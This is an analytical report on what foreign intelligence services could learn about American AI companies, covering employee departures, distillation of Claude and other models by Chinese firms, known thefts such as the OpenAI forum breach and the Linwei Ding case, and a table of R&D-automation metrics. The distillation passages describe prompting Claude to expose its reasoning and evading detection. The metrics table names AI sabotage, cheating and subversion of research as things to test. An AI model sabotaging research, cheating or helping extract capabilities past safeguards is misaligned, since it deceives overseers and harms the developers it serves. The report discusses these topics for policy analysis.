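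This gap in the evidence is little reassurance, because a good intelligence operation leaves little for outsiders to find. A foreign service can send someone to the same conferences and parties as everyone else, and it could also hire people openly. Aschenbrenner imagined a Chinese company offering $100 million to a researcher who knew all the secrets. American companies now reportedly make offers that large, so a foreign bidder would have to compete with legal offers at home, though it might pay far less for a quiet conversation with someone who stays in their job. The rate of leakage to a foreign state is probably well above zero, but none of this evidence measures it.

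Employees who talk can pass on techniques better than company-wide totals, which few of them know. A researcher can say which experiments failed or repeat a rumour that a large training run is about to start, but working out a total means adding up the work of many teams. Even someone who has seen how the company divides its computing power may remember only that research got "about a third".

Executives and research managers are the people most likely to know such totals. Zeki's count excludes both groups, so its figures are a better guide to the movement of people who know techniques than of people who know a company's overall position. Some senior people do leave, including Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, who left in August 2026 to found a start-up with three colleagues. People in posts like his presumably know far more about the company's plans than an ordinary engineer.

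Former employees' knowledge of an AI company's pace of development starts going out of date the day they leave. By May 2026, someone who left Anthropic in January 2025 would have had a badly outdated figure for the share of code written by AI, though most of the techniques they had learned might still have been useful. A foreign intelligence service that relied on former staff for current figures would need a new, well-placed source every few months.

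## What can outsiders learn from papers and from the models themselves?

A foreign intelligence service with no source inside an AI company can still read the company's papers and use its products. The papers used to contain a lot of technical detail. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3, gave the model's size (175 billion parameters), network layout, main training settings, sources of training text and the computing power used to train it. A well-funded competitor could have used the paper as a specification, though it would have had to work out many practical details itself. In March 2023, OpenAI left nearly all of this information out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

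Outsiders now struggle to estimate even how much computing power went into a leading American model. In its May 2026 data, Epoch AI gives a figure for GPT-5 that it marks as speculative, and none for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. It has firmer figures for many Chinese models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.7. These are open-weight models, so anyone can download them and inspect their size and layout. DeepSeek has also published some of its best techniques, including GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses less computing power. American engineers can probably learn more about technique from Chinese developers' publications than Chinese engineers can from American ones.

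Chinese AI companies' openness has limits too. Alibaba releases most of its models openly but keeps the best ones closed (Epoch AI, *Keeping up with the GPTs*, 2026). Epoch AI has no computing figures for several newer Chinese models, including GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6.

American companies still publish test results for the models they release, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how they want their models to behave. Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that companies choose what to share about the speed of AI progress, when, and in what format. A foreign intelligence service can learn a lot from such publications about how well the models perform, but little about the techniques used to build them.

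### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains its own "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, throws out the bad answers and trains the student to imitate the rest. The outputs may be finished answers, code, step-by-step reasoning or records of the teacher using other software to complete a task. The developer can also ask the teacher to grade the student's attempts and use the grades as the reward in reinforcement learning.

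Distillation is an ordinary technique. Google uses it to make its small Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and academics often distil commercial models for research. American companies object when a competitor distils their models, because their terms of service forbid customers from using a model's outputs to build a rival product.

DeepSeek has shown how much a model can gain from training on another model's outputs. It used outputs from its reasoning model, R1, to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, the largest of the trained models (32 billion parameters) scored 72.6%, and the smallest (1.5 billion) scored 28.9%. The training used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) each, or 4 billion tokens in total. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion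 tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

Epoch AI guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation can let a developer reach a given level of ability with several times less computing power. It doubts that the savings would make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, partly because distilled models tend to do worse outside the benchmarks their developers had in mind. A developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably still has to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

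Distillation transfers abilities more readily than the methods behind them. A million solved problems show a student model what a good solution looks like, but not how the teacher's developer chose its data, what it rewarded during training or which experiments failed. Many different training recipes could have produced the same solutions. A competitor that relies on distillation therefore has to distill again each time the teacher improves. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports, for example, that when the company released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

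Reasoning traces, the records of a model working through a problem, reveal more than final answers, and companies try to hide them. But even a complete trace gives only hints about how the developer trained the model to solve such problems.

A foreign developer can also use an American model in its own research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic said that Alibaba had used Claude to develop internal training infrastructure and to advance research on model design. Alibaba would have gained roughly what it gains by hiring a good engineer, and needn't have learned any of Anthropic's secrets.

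### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI opened an investigation with Microsoft soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In February 2026, OpenAI told a U.S. House committee that DeepSeek was using new, disguised methods to evade OpenAI's detection systems. Google reported the same month that it had disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to extract Gemini's reasoning.

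Anthropic, which doesn't sell access to Claude in China, has given the most detailed figures. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, payment methods and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, one of the three. In September it accused seven companies and reported much larger numbers.

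| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Period |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Before the February 2026 disclosure |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Before the February 2026 disclosure |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Before the February 2026 disclosure |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
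| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | June and July 2026 |

Anthropic said Alibaba's operators had made Claude write out its reasoning by adding a fixed instruction to every request, then used the results to train three generations of Qwen models. It said Moonshot had secretly forwarded some of its customers' questions to Claude and presented the replies to them as Kimi's. It also accused three other companies, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax.

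A US National Security Agency advisory of 8 September made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). OpenAI said it had found related activity across more than 15,000 users and had linked a core group of them to Moonshot.

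Moonshot had previously denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose story Internazionale published as *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic had already accused Alibaba of distillation in a letter that became public in June. At that time Tian Feng, the former head of a research institute at SenseTime, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that distillation was a common way to compress models, and called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026).

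The specific accusations rest mainly on server logs that the American companies have not published. Anthropic also has a policy interest in the accusations, because it supports restricting chip exports to China and argued in February that distillation strengthened the case for doing so. But there is independent evidence of the general practice from Reuters, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found that distillation from American models had spread from research into mainstream industrial use. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carried the review, also reports that in July Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique to their American counterparts. The officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

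A company can reduce this kind of leakage, perhaps quickly. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new safeguards had reduced distillers' data collection by 90% to 99%. Anonymous sources claimed that Chinese developers then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but nobody has published technical records that confirm this. If Anthropic's figure is right, a July 2026 estimate of baseline leakage through Claude could have been at least ten times too high by the autumn.

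### Distillation is only one cause of Chinese progress

Some commentators attribute much of China's rise in AI to distillation. Just Security, an online journal on law and security policy, argues that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone. Toner accepts that the evidence of distillation is strong, but she told senators that it was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers could follow American ones so closely. She called Chinese scientists and engineers innovative and warned against making policy as if their advances depended only on theft.

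She also explained that nobody can use distillation to copy a whole model, because it supplies one ingredient, training data, for a longer process. It lets a developer speed up or skip some phases, but the developer still needs computing power, a working training system and people who can run it.

Toner spoke before Anthropic's September disclosure, in which the exchanges attributed to Alibaba alone were more than nine times the total for all three companies in February. The larger number strengthens the evidence that Chinese developers find distillation useful, but none of the disclosures measures how much better their models became.

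### Learning that an approach works

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model. The company explained in general terms that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, and that the model did better when it had longer to think. It hid the raw reasoning and did not publish the training recipe, but competitors now knew that the approach worked.

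Four months later DeepSeek released R1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a post about the WeirdML coding benchmark, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model, though one that did not fully catch up. Several other developers produced reasoning models within months, some with several times less computing power than OpenAI. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after one showed it was possible. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

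An earlier case in biology had much the same pattern. Google DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, before it published the details. A small academic team knew some high-level public facts about the design, but not the exact architecture or the training innovations. Using those facts and its own expertise, the team built RoseTTAFold within seven months. By Epoch AI's reading, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2.

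People still disagree about how independently DeepSeek developed R1. OpenAI suspected distillation, meaning that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek said it had not done so deliberately, but that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek certainly developed some of the method itself. It published GRPO, the reinforcement learning technique it used for R1, in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview.

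All of these explanations could be partly true. DeepSeek may have had the technique already, taken encouragement from o1 and benefited from OpenAI's text in its data. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed, because that would require knowing what DeepSeek had planned before September 2024.

Once a company has released a model, its competitors already have this kind of encouragement. A mandatory report could add to it only by revealing a success the company had not yet made public.

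### What the four-month lag can and can't prove

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. People often use this figure as a rough measure of how far China is behind, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The measure is inexact because China also has closed models and some open ones are American.

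The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag was the number of days since that date. This test favors the open model, which has to beat the older leader in only 5% of simulated rescorings. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher than the older leader's, the average lag grows to six months.

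Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, had scored 153.5. On central estimates, Kimi was therefore at least five months behind at release. But the margins of error on the two scores overlap, so the more generous test can give a shorter lag.

The true lag is probably longer than four months. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't easily prepare for. It suggested that the public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although companies that host open models may run them badly, which would lower their scores on the private ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later estimates of six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of furniture assembly.

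Even a reliable estimate of a four-month lag would be weak evidence of leakage, because things other than theft would also shorten the lag. Developers in both countries read the same research and can have the same idea independently. They can also copy published methods or distil each other's models. The lag is evidence of theft only to the extent that it would be less likely without theft.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a Chinese developer regularly receives stolen secrets. Suppose also that a four-month lag has a 60% chance of occurring if it does, and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Observing the lag should then raise the analyst's estimate only to about 55%:

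0.6 × 0.5 ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.55

The numbers are invented, but a short lag would change the estimate a lot only if it were very unlikely without theft, which is hard to believe given the other explanations for it.

A long lag wouldn't prove that American secrets were safe, either. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A developer with so much less to spend could know every secret and still fall behind. Even if it learned on release day how to reproduce a model, it would need perhaps three months to train its own version.

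Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more of their computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which would be odd if they were regularly receiving complete training recipes. Some researchers look for distinctive words and phrases that one model may have picked up from another. One reading of this evidence is that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give this method, and has heard similar suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

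### What papers and products leave hidden

A foreign developer can't distil a model it can't query. The seven companies' campaigns all targeted Anthropic's generally available models, not the more restricted Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Zhipu first tried to extract cyber capabilities from Fable, which Infobae describes as Anthropic's most advanced model at the time, but found its defences harder to break and switched to the older Opus 4.6.

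The open-model lag also leaves out models that companies keep private. Leading developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, and Epoch AI can score only models with enough public benchmark results. IFP warns that automating research could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it releases. Foreign observers could then stay equally far behind the public models while knowing less about the best private ones.

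Papers and products are also poor guides to the speed of a company's research. A release date doesn't show when the work was finished. Epoch AI, for example, thinks OpenAI probably had o1 ready some time before announcing it. Customers also can't tell from Claude's answers how much of Anthropic's research Claude did. Anthropic has voluntarily published some figures on this, but it can stop whenever it likes.

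Outsiders can follow the construction of a huge data centre, but they cannot see how its owner plans to divide the computing power between research, training and customers. Even Epoch AI, which specialises in estimating AI developers' computing resources, says it lacks the data to compare the overall computing budgets of American and Chinese developers.

Toner wants companies to disclose their internal use of AI and their progress towards automating research. She points out that this information overlaps little with the trade secrets behind their models, and that even commercially sensitive information is already stored inside the companies, where foreign spies can try to steal it.

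## What do known intrusions and thefts show?

Two thefts of AI research secrets are on the public record in some detail. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum at OpenAI, and in 2022 and 2023 an engineer at Google copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents. The cases show that a lone outsider and a single employee could each get at research secrets, but neither shows that a foreign state obtained them.

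### The 2023 breach at OpenAI

The New York Times revealed the OpenAI breach in July 2024, in a story that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The hacker entered the company's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed its latest technologies, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models.

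OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach at a company meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. The public learned of it about 15 months after the staff did. The executives had decided not to disclose it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They saw no threat to national security, because they thought the hacker was acting privately and knew of nothing that linked the intrusion to another country's government.

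Nearly all of these details come from two people who spoke to the newspaper anonymously. On the record, a spokesperson told Fox Business that OpenAI had informed its board and employees about the breach in 2023 and had "identified and fixed the underlying security issue" (*Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*, 2024). This confirms the breach and the internal announcement, but not what the hacker read or how the executives concluded that no government was involved.

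The value of the stolen material depends on what was in the forum, and no public account lists the threads. Researchers might have been explaining a new method, including failed experiments, or chatting about a product launch. The newspaper's sources said only that the hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technologies, which would count as information about technique.

The executives' belief about the hacker is also weaker evidence than it may sound, because they formed it without help from the FBI and the hacker could have had government ties they didn't know about.

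After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI technical program manager who later wrote the *Situational Awareness* essays, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He said that the company had accused him of leaking other information, and that the real motive for firing him was political. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) notes that The Information had reported he was fired over an alleged leak to journalists.

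OpenAI replied that it appreciated the concerns he had raised but that they "did not lead to his separation". It disagreed with his account of its security, and said it had dealt with the breach and told the board before he joined the company. If that timing is right, he knew about the breach second-hand. He could have been right about the company's security whatever the reason it fired him, so the dispute over his dismissal is little evidence about the breach.

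Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, thought the breach was probably one of many. He said in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) that state-backed groups and mercenaries were aggressively targeting AI companies. His guess is reasonable, but he described a motive and did not point to any other break-in at an AI company.

### The Google engineer

The case of Linwei Ding is much better documented, because prosecutors had to prove it to a jury. Ding, a Chinese national, worked on software at Google. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes how he uploaded documents from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account over about a year, while secretly working with two technology companies in China. He was in talks to become chief technology officer of one and founded the other, Shanghai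 Zhisuan Technology.

The documents described how Google builds and runs the data centres that train its large AI models. They covered the design of its own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), its systems of graphics processors, and a custom network card that moves data between machines at high speed. They also covered the software that lets the chips communicate and makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer.

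Much of what Ding took concerns computing hardware, so it isn't an algorithmic insight in RAND's sense, though it would still have been useful to a company trying to train large models. In describing the files, the Justice Department doesn't mention how Google divided its computing power or how far it had automated its research, so someone with all of them might know how to build the data centre but not what Google was doing in it.

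The table gives a timeline of the case, with dates from the Justice Department, NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* and Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Ding joins Google |
| May 2022 | He starts uploading confidential files |
| June 2022 | He discusses becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up |
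| April or May 2023 | The uploads end (the trial evidence and the original indictment differ slightly) |
| December 2023 | He downloads the files to his own computer, and resigns less than two weeks later |
| March 2024 | Prosecutors charge him with four counts of trade secret theft |
| February 2025 | A new indictment charges seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage |
| January 2026 | A jury convicts him on all 14 counts |
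| 20 August 2026 | The judge overturns the seven espionage convictions |
| 1 September 2026 | The judge sentences him to one day less than 12 months in prison |

Google did not discover Ding's year of uploads until about 19 months after he began. According to the March 2024 indictment, it found them at the end of December 2023, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Prosecutors also said that he had an intern use his Google identification card while he was in China, so that he would seem to be at the office.

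He had been fairly open in China about where his ideas came from. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated in November 2023, which mentioned his experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". If he had kept quiet, Google might have taken even longer to notice, or never noticed.

Theft of trade secrets is a crime no matter who benefits, but to prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. They cited evidence that he planned to help two entities controlled by that government. They also cited his application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, in which he said he wanted to help China's computing infrastructure reach international standards. But he applied to the programme in late 2023, months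 after the uploads had ended. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that no rational jury could be sure that Ding had the necessary knowledge or intent while he was taking the files.

At trial, lawyers for former Google engineer Ding argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret. The Justice Department described the verdict as the first conviction on economic espionage charges related to AI. The department is appealing against the judge's ruling, and Ding is appealing against his remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

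The ruling concerned Ding's intent, so it doesn't settle whether any Chinese official saw the files. Prosecutors had a complete record of the uploads and a defendant who had advertised his plans, but they could not convince the judge of a link to a government. An intelligence analyst doesn't need proof beyond reasonable doubt, but would still have to infer that link.

On 19 October the US State Department sanctioned the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus, three companies linked to it, and Zhisuan. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on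 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The sanctions are based on the State Department's own findings, which no court has tested.

It is also unclear whether anyone gained much from the theft. Zhisuan developed a software platform to help train AI models, but by the time of the sentencing Ding's lawyers described the company as defunct.

### Eight stolen hacking tools

A recent case from outside AI is more clearly connected to a foreign government. Between 2022 and 2025 Peter Williams, an Australian executive at the American defence contractor L3Harris, stole eight of his employer's zero-day exploits, techniques for attacking software through flaws that nobody has fixed yet. He pleaded guilty in 2025 to two counts of trade secret theft, according to Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026).

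In February 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on a Russian broker, Operation Zero, in connection with the theft. The broker openly advertises that it resells such tools to customers including the Russian government, according to the U.S. State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). A thief in Williams's position doesn't need to know any spies, because a broker can find the buyer. The OpenAI hacker could have found a buyer the same way, though nobody has published evidence of a sale.

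The thefts went on for about three years at a company that makes hacking tools. An AI company's security team might do better, but that is an optimistic assumption. Zero-day exploits are easier to sell than most AI research secrets, though. A buyer can test an exploit immediately and use it without understanding how its inventor found it, but may need months of work and a lot of computing power to get any value from a training method.

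### What stolen secrets were worth to East Germany

Criminal cases show what a thief took but rarely what the recipient gained. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) measures the gain using the records of East Germany's foreign intelligence service, part of the Ministry for State Security (Stasi). The service's scientific and technical database listed 189,725 pieces of information received from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Each entry had a date, a source and keywords describing the content.

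The economists used the keywords to assign the information to 16 industries. For each industry, they compared the amount that had arrived with later changes in the productivity gap between East and West Germany. They measured productivity as total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They allowed for how far behind each East German industry had started, and for each country's own research, which they estimated from patent applications.

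An industry might have received more stolen information because it was already improving, which would make espionage look more useful than it was. To check for this, the economists looked at what happened when some informants suddenly stopped supplying information, and separately at information from those who had been active since the beginning. Both checks gave somewhat larger effects than the main analysis. The economists also found no effect on West Germany's productivity relative to other developed countries, as one would expect if only East Germany was using the stolen material.

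"Industrial Espionage and Productivity" estimates that without espionage, East German productivity relative to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. If East German productivity was actually 40% of the West German level, for example, it would have been about 35% without espionage. The gains came mainly from a few high-quality pieces of information and were particularly large in industries close to the West German technological frontier.

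The size of the effect is uncertain. Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, put the productivity gap in 1989 at 189% and estimated that it would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. This implies that East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been only 2% or 3% lower, so the published estimate is several times larger. In electronics, the Stasi's main target, the estimated effect was large even in the earlier version, with a gap of 416% that would have been 562% without espionage.

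The data have other limits. The economists worked from the 2,000 most common keywords and could assign just over half of them to an industry. Their main measure counts items, so a computer blueprint counts the same as a minor memo. Patents are only a rough guide to how much research a country does, especially in a planned economy.

East Germany differed from today's China in ways that make the comparison hard to use. A Western embargo cut it off from advanced technology, and it had little access to the trade, foreign investment and migration through which countries usually learn from each other. Chinese AI developers can read American papers, hire people trained abroad and distil American models, so they are more likely to already know what a stolen secret would reveal. But they are much closer to the frontier than most East German industries were, and the study found that gains were largest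 close to the frontier. It isn't obvious which difference matters more.

East German industries that received more stolen information tended to do less research of their own. An AI developer that relied on theft might likewise find it hard to overtake the companies it stole from.

The Stasi's records also help in judging what spies tend to obtain. The median informant supplied four items over a career, while the most productive, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, supplied 5,344. Many informants were mid-level engineers rather than department heads. Like most staff who change employers, people in similar jobs at an AI company would be better sources on its techniques than on its pace of progress.

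Even a well-run intelligence service could take a long time to deliver what its customers wanted. In November 1986 the East German manufacturer Carl Zeiss Jena asked for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip. They arrived between May and September 1988, at least 18 months after the request. With an 18-month delay, a quarterly figure on research automation would be six quarters old when it arrived. But this is only one case, and a hacker already inside the right network could copy a spreadsheet in seconds.

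### Reasoning about thefts that nobody has detected

The known cases give only a lower bound on what spies and thieves have taken from AI companies, because no archive like the Stasi database exists for these thefts. That database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall only by luck, as Glitz and Meyersson point out, and without it nobody could have counted the informants or measured what they supplied.

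The number of known thefts is a lower bound, and for espionage, scaling it up gives an unreliable estimate of the total. Analysts sometimes divide the known cases by the share that they think come to light, so if one theft in ten becomes public, two known thefts imply about 20. But the thefts that become public aren't a random sample. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks cases of Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that other cases had features in common with Ding's but were "not quite as blatantly" done. A professional service would avoid advertising what it stole to investors, so its thefts are less likely to become public, and its thefts matter most here.

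Suppose that foreign services have carried out five successful thefts from AI companies and that each has a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that none of them has done so is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. An analyst who started out thinking that five such thefts and no such thefts were equally likely, and then found no public case, should lower the probability of the five only from 50% to about 44%:

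0.77 × 0.5 ÷ (0.77 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.44

The lack of a proven state theft gives AI companies little reassurance. But people who say that foreign services already know everything need other evidence, because a public record with no proven thefts is slightly more likely if none have happened.

Some of that evidence concerns what skilled hackers can do. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to Congress in June 2024 about how Chinese hackers had used the company's systems to attack federal government networks. If they could do that, they could probably break into an AI company too. RAND's workshop participants similarly judged many methods of theft feasible for capable states. So it would be unwise to put the baseline near zero. But being able to break into a company doesn't mean that an intelligence service has done so, or that it found what it wanted if it did.

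The dates of the known thefts also weaken the claim that foreign services already know what a report would contain. The OpenAI hacker was reading the forum about 18 months before the company released its first reasoning model. Ding's uploads stopped in the spring of 2023. Some of the stolen techniques may still be in use, but nobody could have learned from either theft how much of OpenAI's or Google's research was done by AI systems in late 2026.

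To know that, a foreign service would need a current, well-placed source. It could have one, since Ding copied files for about a year without Google stopping him, and Williams stole for about three years. But an analyst who saw a 30% chance that a service had such a source in a particular company would still have to assume a 70% chance that an accurate report told the service something new.

Better estimates would require better records of the thefts that companies discover. OpenAI knew about its breach by April 2023, but its executives chose not to tell the FBI. If other companies have made the same choice, even American officials with access to classified intelligence may have incomplete records.

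## Which reported figures would be new to a foreign intelligence service?

A foreign intelligence service that has stolen a company's design documents may still not know how much of the company's research is done by AI systems. It can learn other facts about AI research automation without spying, because companies publish them or sell products that reveal them.

The 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, include facts of both kinds. Five come from experiments on AI systems, two from staff surveys, three from records of daily research, and four from information about the organisation.

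| Type | Metric | Sensitivity | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI research tasks | Low | Companies with strong scores will probably publish them anyway |
| Experiments | AI systems, people and mixed teams compared on the same tasks | Low to moderate | Results could contradict marketing claims or alarm the public |
| Experiments | Tests of whether oversight catches a model told to sabotage research | Low to moderate | A detailed breakdown could reveal ways to attack |
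| Experiments | Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as sabotage or cheating | Low to moderate | Bad results could reflect poorly on products |
| Experiments | Compute-efficiency gains | Low to moderate | Lagging companies may not want to show where they stand |
| Surveys | Staff views on how much AI speeds up their work | Low | Subjective answers tell competitors little |
| Surveys | AI use in major decisions | High | Answers probably reveal internal decision-making and strategy |
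| Records | How researchers spend their time | Low to moderate | Detailed breakdowns could reveal priorities or weaknesses |
| Records | Defects in AI-generated work | Moderate to high | Results could expose poor oversight and raise safety concerns |
| Records | Incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research | Moderate to high | Details could damage confidence in products and reveal vulnerabilities |
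| Organisation | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Pay data could cause friction, and staff targets could reveal research strategy |
| Organisation | Division of computing power | High | Figures reveal resources relative to competitors, and research productivity |
| Organisation | Capital share of research spending | Moderate | The figure shows how a company spends, but not its techniques or abilities |
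| Organisation | Lists of what AI systems may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Details could reveal security practices and vulnerabilities |

Chan and colleagues don't single out foreign intelligence services in their ratings or consider whether a service could get each figure another way. Readers have to infer this from how other knowledge has leaked, and the conclusion differs considerably across the four metrics below.

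### Scores on AI research tasks

Several public tests measure how well a model can do parts of an AI researcher's job. In SWE-bench, the model fixes real bugs in software projects. In PaperBench, it tries to reproduce published research from scratch, and RE-Bench compares its research engineering with that of human experts. Chan and colleagues would also report time horizons, which measure the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete at a set success rate.

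A foreign laboratory can run many of these tests itself on any model it can access. For a released model, a mandatory report would probably add almost nothing new, even if no one at the company leaks information.

A foreign intelligence service would learn more from a score for a model that the company uses internally but hasn't released than from a score for a public model. An employee might tell a friend that the new model is much better at coding, but a score would show how much better, and customers can't test the model themselves. IFP wants companies to disclose the performance gap between their public and internal models.

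Even a precise score reveals little about a company's pace. The tests leave out much of what makes research hard, such as vague goals and coordination between projects, and models can quickly reach the top of the scale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI systems are speeding up AI development.

### Compute-efficiency gains

This metric is the percentage reduction, over a year, in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a company needs half as much as it did last year to reach the same test score, the reduction is 50%, or a twofold gain in efficiency. The company measures this by comparing models that it trained or ran with different amounts of computing power.

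Outsiders can't easily calculate how fast an American company's training efficiency is improving, because they don't know how much computing power went into its models. Estimates for the whole field also vary widely. One measured a threefold yearly gain up to 2023, while IFP thinks training efficiency may now be rising at least tenfold a year. Threefold and tenfold gains would reduce the computing power needed for the same performance by 67% and 90% respectively.

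A Chinese developer knows its own rate of improvement. If that rate is threefold a year and an official report says an American competitor's is tenfold, the developer learns that it is missing something important, but not what it is missing. It probably couldn't have learned this from papers, products or an ordinary employee, though a thief with enough internal training records might be able to work out the competitor's rate.

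If a foreign developer is close to the frontier, "low to moderate" seems to understate how sensitive a single company's figure is. Chan and colleagues consider an industry-wide figure less sensitive. That seems right, because it wouldn't show which company had pulled ahead.

The figure is also easy to misread, because some techniques save more as models get larger. In a comparison that Chan and colleagues cite, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older network design when training used 10¹⁵ calculations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Two companies using the same technique could therefore report very different gains. A foreign intelligence service that didn't know the scale of the training might search for a technique that its own country's developers already have.

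### AI use in major decisions

Here the company would ask its researchers about decisions such as launching a training run, dividing computing power between teams or releasing a model. For each decision, the researchers would say whether an AI system had proposed the options, analysed data, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. They would also rate how crucial its contribution was and say what human oversight there was.

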